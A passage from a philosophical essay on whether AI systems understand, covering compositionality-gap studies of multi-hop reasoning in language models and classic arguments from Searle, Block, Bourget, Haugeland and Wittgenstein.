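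Jonathan Kvanvig agrees that the connection has to be real. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2003 book, *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, quotes his definition of understanding as "a body of information together with the grasping of explanatory connections" within it. DePaul and Grimm (2007) explain in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge* that he thinks it doesn't matter how lucky someone was to acquire the information. His example is a reader who happens to pick up an accurate book on why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, when most books on the subject are full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that she knows why they did, since she could easily have picked up another book, but Kvanvig thinks she still understands why.

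Grimm thinks luck can undermine understanding too. In his example, a blacksmith heats chestnuts on his anvil until they explode, and times a light tap of his hammer for the same moment. One day the anvil is cold, and the hammer blow itself shatters the chestnut. Becky, who is watching, concludes that the hammer shattered it. She is right, but she would have drawn the same conclusion on the other days, when it was false, so Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

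Catherine Elgin disagrees with both about truth. According to Grimm, she holds that some understanding comes precisely from idealisations that depart from the truth. On her view, EQUATION can help someone understand how things fall even though it leaves out air resistance.

These differences affect what a tester should look for. On Zagzebski's view, a model that correctly answered every question about how a disease's causes and symptoms are related would still not understand the disease unless it was aware of understanding it. On Kvanvig's view, a model could understand Comanche history even if its training text was accurate only by chance, if a model can grasp connections at all. Grimm's requirement is the easiest to test, at least in part, because a tester could show Becky a hundred chestnuts and find that her explanation is right about only one.

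### Can a test detect whether a system combines its capacities?

The main reply to the critic is that combining capacities is also something a system does, so researchers can test it. The novelist Vladimir Nabokov had his literature students draw the layout of Dr Jekyll's house, which required them to put together details from different parts of the book. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) use this example in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, where they propose describing what someone understands by how they compose relevant inputs into outputs, as judged by a person or system acting as a verifier. But their notion of composing is so broad that LOOK-UP composes whenever it turns a question into an answer. A test that meets the critic's objection has to require several capacities that a system could also use separately.

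Suppose a diagnosis requires all five capacities on the original list, and each succeeds for 90% of patients. If their failures are independent, all five will succeed for

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of patients. A success rate of 40% on the whole diagnosis would therefore suggest that the system has trouble combining its capacities.

But independence is a strong assumption. If all five capacities failed on the same patients, they would all succeed for the other 90%. If no two ever failed on the same patient, each would fail on a different 10%, and all five would succeed for only 50%. So a rate of 55% doesn't necessarily mean the system has trouble combining the capacities, and it could have a lot of trouble even at 59%. A better method is to test every step on the same patient, then count failures on the whole diagnosis only among patients for whom every step succeeded.

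### Two-step questions

Researchers have applied this method to questions that combine two facts. To say when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, a model needs to know that John Boyne wrote it and that he was born in 1971. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong when it gets both steps right separately. If it gets both steps right for 100 books but answers only 60 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

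Ofir Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found it in newer models too. They used four kinds of problem, including adding 100 to a number and then doubling it:

| Models compared | Gap in the earlier or smaller model | Gap in the other model |
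|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% | 18% |

A model may get a step right once without reliably knowing the fact, so poor recall could explain part of the gap. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, counted a fact as known only if a model gave it correctly however they phrased the question. They then asked the models which of two events came first. Three small models that knew the facts about equally well failed on 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 such questions. The samples are small, but the difference between 0 of 17 and 9 of 19 is unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the critic's second premise, because the three models would have scored about the same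 on a test of recall.

Missing facts can't explain all such failures. Yu and colleagues also gave one model invented facts about family relationships, positions and numbers in the prompt. It still failed 28 of the 36 problems whose parts it could do separately. Other errors suggest a model stopped after the first step. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three very small models recalled nearly all the single facts but correctly combined only about half of 20 pairs. They often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

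Larger models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models many questions that required combining facts and had them answer immediately. One question asked which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini also got 34% of three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four steps. These rates count all wrong answers, so some of the errors will come from not knowing a fact rather than failing to combine facts.

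### Why a network can know two facts and not connect them

A transformer passes each question through a fixed series of layers, so the order of its steps matters. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model learned all the individual facts, but it could answer a new two-step question only if the question's second fact had already been the second step of another question in training.

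The lower layers found the intermediate answer correctly. The upper layers then had to apply the second fact to it, but they had never learned to do this for facts that appeared in training only on their own. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it.

The program for falls and trains would have a similar problem if it always ran EQUATION before the train formula, because the 2 would arrive too late. Running the whole program twice would solve this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly fed the network's result back through the same layers, and the network then handled every type of new two-step question. Written reasoning probably helps language models for the same reason, since the model's intermediate answer goes back in at the first layer. In tests by Yu and colleagues, written reasoning cut failures to between a third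 and a fifth of what they had been.

Failing a two-step question without written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a system can't put things together. People often need a pencil too.

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model combined two steps, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers in the activity of a small Llama 3 model. They usually found the English opposite when the model correctly gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, but they usually found no trace of the director when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. The model may have learned to go straight from film to year. Their method could also have missed a representation of the director, but it worked for the Spanish words, so it seems likely that the model handles the two tasks differently.

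### Is combination a sixth capacity?

Someone who favours the list could add combination to it as a sixth capacity. The critic can then repeat the objection, because a system could pass a separate test of each of the six and still not bring them together. Adding a seventh capacity would leave the same problem.

But the objection recurs only if combination is tested separately from the other capacities. A system that answers a two-step question by finding the first fact and applying the second to it has already combined the two, so it needs no further capacity to connect its recall with its "combining". Combination is a way of using the other capacities, just as a bicycle's assembly is a way of arranging its parts.

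This answers the regress, but defenders of the constitution thesis have to replace it with a more plausible one, that understanding consists of the listed capacities working together rather than just the capacities themselves.

Testers also have a practical problem, because five capacities can combine in 26 ways (10 pairs, 10 sets of three, 5 sets of four and 1 set of five), even before anyone varies the subject. If a system that could combine capacities in one way could usually do so in others, a few tests would be enough. Several results suggest otherwise:

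- Yu and colleagues trained a model to combine four facts. Its failures on four-fact questions fell by 45 points or more, while its knowledge of the facts hardly changed. But training on questions of one length helped only a little with longer ones.
- Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could add two remembered numbers 86% of the time, but could name the element with that total as its atomic number only 7% of the time.
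- *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could combine a newly taught fact with a familiar one, but not two newly taught facts.

A report should therefore state what a system combined and under what conditions, including whether it could write down its steps.

### Does compression restore unity?

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has argued that understanding is a form of compression. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) describes this idea as having a compact representation from which one can recover relevant information, instead of a long list of disconnected facts. If he is right, understanding could be a single thing even though people use many capacities to recognise it.

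Freeborn gives a standard way to measure this. A rule H compresses data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data listed in full, L(H) is the length of the rule, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the rule leaves out. If LOOK-UP's table has 100 distances that take 10 bits each, L(D) is 1,000 bits. EQUATION might take 30 bits, plus 3 bits per distance to correct for air resistance, which makes 330.

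The same measure can show how closely two subjects fit together. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state that a distance grows with the square of another quantity, and 10 bits to state a constant. Separate rules for falling objects and braking cars take 30 bits each, or 60 in total. One rule with two constants takes 40, and the 20 bits saved measure what the two subjects share.

But a short description can unify the wrong things. Extending the same rule to square carpets would take another 10 bits, and nobody would understand falling any better. Freeborn adds that shortcuts compress too, as when an image classifier relies on the background of its training pictures, so compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Compression can also leave out what we want to know. In Wei's example, lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line might have caused a forest fire. An explanation that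 covers all four doesn't specify which one did.

Compression also concerns how information fits together, and a system can compress information without using its capacities together. For example, a program could store the 40-bit rule for falls and braking but have no way to use the 2 seconds from the train for the falling object.

### Real understanding in disconnected pieces

Freeborn treats unity as an ideal that a system can approach, not as a condition for understanding anything. According to Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep learning systems often have real but fragmented understanding. The hypothesis covers neural networks in general, and Freeborn leaves its application to language models for later work.

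Freeborn explains unity using an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the other parts, while in a "monstrous" one, each part has only its own evidence. A measurement that agrees with EQUATION supports its predictions for every other time. A new measurement in PATCHWORK, the system that joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines, supports only the lines on either side of it. The network that learned modular addition went from monstrous to unified. Its memorised sums did not support one another, but the rule it learned later covered all of them.

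Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because training finds them more easily, and because a network that already makes few errors is under little pressure to reorganise. The addition network did reorganise because its training penalised large weights and there was a simple rule to find.

A designer can also build unity into a system. Freeborn trained two small systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It matched the observations and filled the gaps between them, but it didn't represent an orbit. The other had a built-in assumption that Mars follows an ellipse around the sun. Training gave it an eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. Freeborn accepts that it is debatable how much of this understanding to credit to the learned part of the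 system.

If the hypothesis is right, a network may understand some parts of a subject and not others, so a single verdict on whether it understands the subject will mislead. That supports the reporting thesis. But separate scores can fail to show how disconnected the pieces are. PATCHWORK and a unified model of a skydiver's fall could score the same on every familiar time and differ only when something changed.

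Testers could check how the parts fit together by changing one fact and seeing what else changes. Suppose a researcher corrects a model's record of Martin Scorsese's birth year, then asks when the director of *Cape Fear* was born. A model that works out who directed the film and then recalls his birth year should give the new year, but one that learned to go straight from the film to the year may keep giving the old one. The share of dependent answers that change would be useful to report beside the separate scores.

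### Is human understanding more unified?

Freeborn suspects that much human understanding is piecemeal too. A physicist doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch a ball, and would probably miss it on the Moon, where Newton's laws also hold. Chess grandmasters likewise rely mostly on recognising patterns and can't fully put their skill into words. These examples don't measure how piecemeal human understanding is, and the studies of two-step questions described above compared models only with one another rather than with people.

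Explicit theories give people some of the unity that their everyday skills lack. Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets, and physicists can write them down, criticise them and teach them. But a physicist can know the laws and still not use them when catching a ball, just as Feynman's students knew about Brewster's angle but didn't apply it. A critic who says that fractured understanding isn't understanding would have to deny that a good fielder understands anything about how balls fly. If that is too strict, a machine's grasp of a subject can be in pieces and still count as understanding.

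## The objection that no set of capacities amounts to understanding

Several philosophers hold that a system could have all the relevant abilities, and use them together smoothly, without understanding anything. They disagree about whether such a system would lack meaning, the right inner process, conscious experience, or concern for the truth. Any of these requirements would count against the constitution thesis, but someone can reject that thesis and still accept the reporting thesis.

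### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could make similar inferences. Some AI researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story.

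Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, he is receiving stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument is:

1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, according to rules.
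2. A person could follow the rules of any program for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding Chinese.

Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English better than French and French better than German. But he says that his adding machine and Schank's computer understand nothing. Separate scores for five capacities would not change his mind, because he thinks the computer has no understanding to divide.

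According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland objects that nobody ever suggested the part following the rules would understand Chinese.

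Memorising the rules doesn't settle whether the system understands, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. A man's immune system can tell apart viruses he has never heard of. If he memorised a rulebook for chess with every move in an unfamiliar code, he could beat a grandmaster by post without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle could reply that playing chess well isn't the same as understanding it, and he complains that the only evidence that the system understands is its good answers. That complaint is fair, but his own main evidence that the system doesn't understand is that the man doesn't.

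The example may also mislead us about scale. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications and 7 billion additions to produce one word fragment. A man who did one of these operations every second, without stopping, would take about 440 years. It is hard to know how far to trust an intuition about someone who does all that in his head.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera and limbs that connect its symbols to the world. Searle notes that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. Like his answer to the systems reply, this answer proves little if the whole robot could understand something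 that he doesn't.

The robot matters more to the constitution thesis than the original room does, because the thesis counts grounding among the capacities that make up understanding. Searle objects that the room's symbols don't symbolise anything, much like the objection to the octopus that answers telegraph messages. Defenders of the thesis can agree that a room without grounding doesn't understand. But the robot has perceptual grounding, so if it had the other capacities too and still understood nothing, the thesis would be false.

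Searle thinks the robot would lack the causal powers of a brain. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have these powers, but he thinks a program alone can't supply them, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Rapaport (1985), in *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room*, replies that Searle never specifies what these powers are. Rapaport compares understanding to music. A recording of music is still music, and understanding may likewise be something abstract that brains and computers can both produce. Sloman similarly points out that although a simulated tornado won't make anyone wet, a robot can really obey commands and teach people.

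Much therefore depends on whether simulated understanding is real understanding, as simulated music is real music, or whether it is more like simulated rain, which gets nothing wet. Causal reasoning, at least, seems closer to music, since a program that correctly predicts the effect of closing a valve has made a real prediction. Searle would say that it is a prediction only because people interpret the output that way. This disagreement doesn't affect the reporting thesis, because Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's and argues about what they show.

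### A machine that stores every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument is harder to resist than Searle's because it needs only one program, while Searle's is meant to cover every possible program. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block considers the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds those that start with all three lines so far, and so on.

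This machine is intelligent on the view Block is considering, because it can reply sensibly to anything. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on the process that produces the replies. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but the games are not evidence that he is intelligent.

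Block's argument rules out only certain processes, such as looking up replies that somebody else thought of. It doesn't require machines to work like people. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours.

The machine would also be impossibly large. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes

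(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to be right about possible machines as well as real ones. But size does matter when we ask what today's models are doing. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain a table like this, though it may have memorised many passages.

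Drew McDermott, who warned AI researchers in the 1970s against naming a program UNDERSTAND, questions whether the table-lookup machine is really so stupid. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he points out that nobody has to write the replies by hand. Engineers could in principle automatically convert an intelligent program into a table of what it would say in every conversation. He thinks anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

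The falling-objects example suggests that such a conversion can lose something. Suppose an engineer uses EQUATION to fill LOOK-UP's table for every tenth of a second. The distances now come from Newton's laws, but the table has no single number that someone could change to make it work on the Moon. Block's machine would pass a test about the Moon because its table includes conversations about the Moon, but its internal structure would still reveal that it is a lookup table. If an engineer deleted one stored reply, only the conversations that used that reply would be affected. By contrast, disabling the circuit in the network that learned modular addition affected new sums in general.

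Block's argument therefore counts against purely behavioural tests, but not against tests that also examine internal processes. It still comes up in debates about AI. A reader's comment on Leiter Reports (2026) used a lookup table to criticise the definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. But *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. One obvious behavioural difference is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, though Block points out that people don't last forever either.

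Whether the machine is a counterexample to the constitution thesis depends on how we define the capacities. Abstraction, as defined here, requires representing what different cases have in common. The machine stores each conversation separately, so defenders of the thesis can say that it lacks abstraction. But they then can't define capacities purely by behaviour, because the machine would have abstraction if that only meant answering unfamiliar questions correctly. The reporting thesis doesn't have this problem, as long as reports describe a system's mechanism as well as its scores.

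### Is grasping something a conscious experience?

Jane had smoked for over fifteen years and was fully informed about the dangers. She quit when a colleague who smoked got lung cancer. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that she had learned nothing that should have changed her estimate of the risk, but that she now grasped that smoking was dangerous, where before she had only believed it.

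In another of Bourget's examples, you know from someone you trust that a proof is valid, and you have followed every step, but you see why the conclusion follows only after many attempts. He also quotes Knut Nordby, who was completely colour-blind and wrote that his thorough theoretical knowledge of colour could not help him understand "the true nature of colours".

Bourget compares two theories of what changes in such cases. On the inferential theory, people grasp a fact when it plays the right part in their reasoning. On the phenomenal theory, which he finds more plausible, grasping is a matter of conscious experience. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney agrees and describes grasping as matching the objects of our experience with those of our thought. If understanding requires grasping, and grasping requires consciousness, a system without consciousness can't understand anything, however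 well it reasons.

Jane's case is weak support for the phenomenal theory, since our main evidence that she grasped the danger is that she acted on it. Nordby's case is stronger support, but he lacked perceptual grounding as well as colour experience, because he couldn't pick out a red tomato by its colour. A camera system that sorts tomatoes by colour has that grounding and may have no experiences. Anyone who thinks such a system wouldn't understand what red is, even if it could also answer every question about red light, has a reason to reject the constitution thesis, at least for colours.

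Extending this from colours to everything else is a much bigger step. Bourget thinks people hardly grasp very large numbers or six-dimensional shapes. He suggests we use symbols and rules instead, which would explain why 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious and the same multiplication in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, isn't. Yet a mathematician who proves theorems about six-dimensional shapes surely understands them, even if she can't picture one. So understanding in mathematics seems to depend mostly on something other than grasping in Bourget's sense.

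The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to having it. In Rozenblit and Keil's study, people became less confident that they understood everyday devices after trying to explain them. One of Bourget's own examples may also illustrate this. He says we better grasp that the sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the earth if we picture a basketball next to an apple seed. But the sun's diameter is about 109 times the earth's, so if the sun were a basketball 24 centimetres across, the earth would be 2.2 millimetres across, about the size of a mustard seed. An apple seed is usually 7 or 8 millimetres long, so the picture gives a satisfying sense of the difference but makes the earth several times too big.

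Bourget can accept this, because he says that we can grasp things that are false. Having an experience is also different from judging that one understands, so mistaken judgements don't refute the phenomenal theory. But they show that neither a person's sense of understanding a subject nor a machine's claim to have that sense is good evidence of understanding. The feeling can also be missing when a good explanation is available. Mckilliam (2025) suggests in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that consciousness might still seem mysterious after scientists had explained it.

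If the phenomenal theory is right, the constitution thesis is false, because the five capacities don't include experience. The reporting thesis would be unaffected, but a report would have to leave the entry for experience blank, since there is no accepted way to measure it.

### Caring whether one gets it right

Haugeland's objection, as Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises it, is that "computers don't give a damn". Some stories make sense only to someone who can feel shame or embarrassment. To translate a story about an embarrassing incident into German, for instance, a translator has to understand why it was embarrassing. In the 2006 interview, Haugeland gives a more general argument:

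1. A thought can be about something only if it can be right or wrong, depending on how that thing is.
2. For scientific claims, this requires people who are committed to resolving conflicts between theory and observation, and who will sometimes give up the whole theory.
3. Computers can't take responsibility in this way.
4. So they can't have the kind of thoughts that scientists have about the world.

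EQUATION illustrates his point. Its answer for the skydiver was far too large, but the program wouldn't register a problem even if somebody typed in the correct figure. A physicist who made the same prediction would be bothered and look for what she had left out.

The second premise is doubtful if we apply it to all thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a neuron with the function of detecting edges can misrepresent what is there, even though neurons don't care about anything. Haugeland partly allows for this, since he is describing a kind of thought he believes only humans have. But then his argument shows at most that machines lack that kind of thought, not that they understand nothing.

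He supports the third premise by arguing that people can decide whether to follow a rule, while a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. Someone might reply that conscience is just a person's highest-priority program. Haugeland calls that idea "absurd, and even vile", which is a weak argument against it. Sloman agrees that caring about what we understand is a major part of human understanding, but he thinks a machine could have parts that generate and compare its own motives. If those motives developed over years of experience, they would not simply be the programmer's. An article in Epoché Magazine (2023) likewise suggests that we might eventually make computers give a damn.

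Defenders of the constitution thesis might add caring to the list as another capacity. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) rejects such "additive" theories and treats caring as a precondition for understanding. On this view, a machine that scored well on recall and causal reasoning would have something different from a person's understanding, rather than part of it, and adding more capacities to the list would not change that.

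Researchers can at least test for the behaviour Haugeland describes. They could give a system a measurement that conflicts with its prediction, then record whether it notices, looks for the cause and, if necessary, gives up its theory. A good result would be worth reporting even to someone who denies that the system cares.

### Wittgenstein on knowing how to go on

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines one person writing the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29 while another watches and suddenly says, "Now I can go on!" The watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or may simply write 41 without thinking of any rule. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding itself. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. He advises us not to think of understanding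 as a mental process and to look at the circumstances in which we say that someone can go on.

This counts against identifying understanding with a conscious experience. It also seems to favour treating understanding as a list of abilities, since what the woman can go on to do matters more than what passed through her mind. Block quotes a similar view from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would have as good a claim as we do to know that language, whatever its internal mechanism.

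Block's machine is a difficult case for Dummett. Wittgenstein's approach can deal with it more easily, because the relevant circumstances can include how someone produced an answer. If we discovered the woman had copied 41 from a hidden sheet of paper, we would take back what we had said about her. We could do the same for a machine that turned out to be reading from a table.

But Wittgenstein's approach also counts against any fixed list. He describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing he is carrying on in the same way. No particular number of correct answers guarantees that a pupil has understood. Teachers can stop testing after a few correct answers only because most pupils go wrong in familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues warn that this may not be true of language models.

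Wittgenstein also argued that no single feature is common to everything we call a game. Board games, ball games and solitaire resemble one another in various overlapping ways, as members of a family do. If "understanding" works like "game", different cases will call for different abilities. Understanding how an engine works takes a lot of causal reasoning, while understanding a pun takes very little. Sloman's cluster view is similar. Both views conflict with the constitution thesis but fit the reporting thesis well, provided that reports describe the circumstances in which a system succeeded.

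### What we would lose without the word

Alan Turing made the best-known attempt to replace a word like "understanding". In 1950 he proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, instead of whether machines can think. Turing later said, as McDermott reports, that the two questions were not the same but that his was near enough for present purposes, yet people still ask the original question.

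The word "understanding" is useful partly because we can't list in advance everything we need to trust someone with. When a doctor says that a colleague understands blood thinners, she means that the colleague will probably cope with patients whose problems nobody has written down. A list of test scores covers only the kinds of case that someone tested. She could instead call the colleague "reliable with unfamiliar patients who take blood thinners", which conveys most of the same meaning. But she would still be making the same prediction about untested cases, so she would gain little from the change.

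The loss would be greater in judgements of responsibility. A patient can't give informed consent to an operation without understanding the risks. We also blame a nurse more for giving a lethal dose if he understood that it was lethal. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), the computer scientist John McCarthy asks whether machines understand, and in the same list whether they promise, owe, have duties or deserve punishment. If we dropped the word "understand", we would still have to decide which capacities a promise or a punishment requires.

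We could keep the word "understanding" for people and drop it only for machines. This might help with responsibility, because a hospital would find it harder to blame a model for a wrong dose if people no longer said that the model understood the risk. But it would be a bad rule if machines later came to have whatever makes people responsible, because it would settle whether they were responsible by definition.

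Sloman expected people to go on asking whether a machine really thinks or feels. He compares this to pointing at a spot in empty space and asking whether your finger will really be in that same location in five minutes. Since Einstein, we no longer suppose that a location stays the same apart from its relations to other things. Sloman thinks the question about machines is similarly confused if we treat it as purely factual, but that we still face an ethical question, which calls for a practical decision about how to treat the machines of the future, "if they leave us any choice".

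Searle and Bourget would deny that this is mainly for us to decide. If understanding requires certain causal powers or conscious experience, a machine either has them or it doesn't, and we could decide wrongly.

Pain matters however little the one who feels it understands, so we would still have reason to care about it if we dropped the word "understanding". A newborn baby understands very little, and nobody thinks that makes it acceptable to hurt one. But understanding affects what else we may owe a being, such as an explanation of a decision or a request for its consent. It can also make some harms worse, since only someone who understands that she is about to die can dread it. Researchers can leave the word out of their test reports without losing any of this, but a society deciding how to treat its machines would need the word, or another that raised the same questions.
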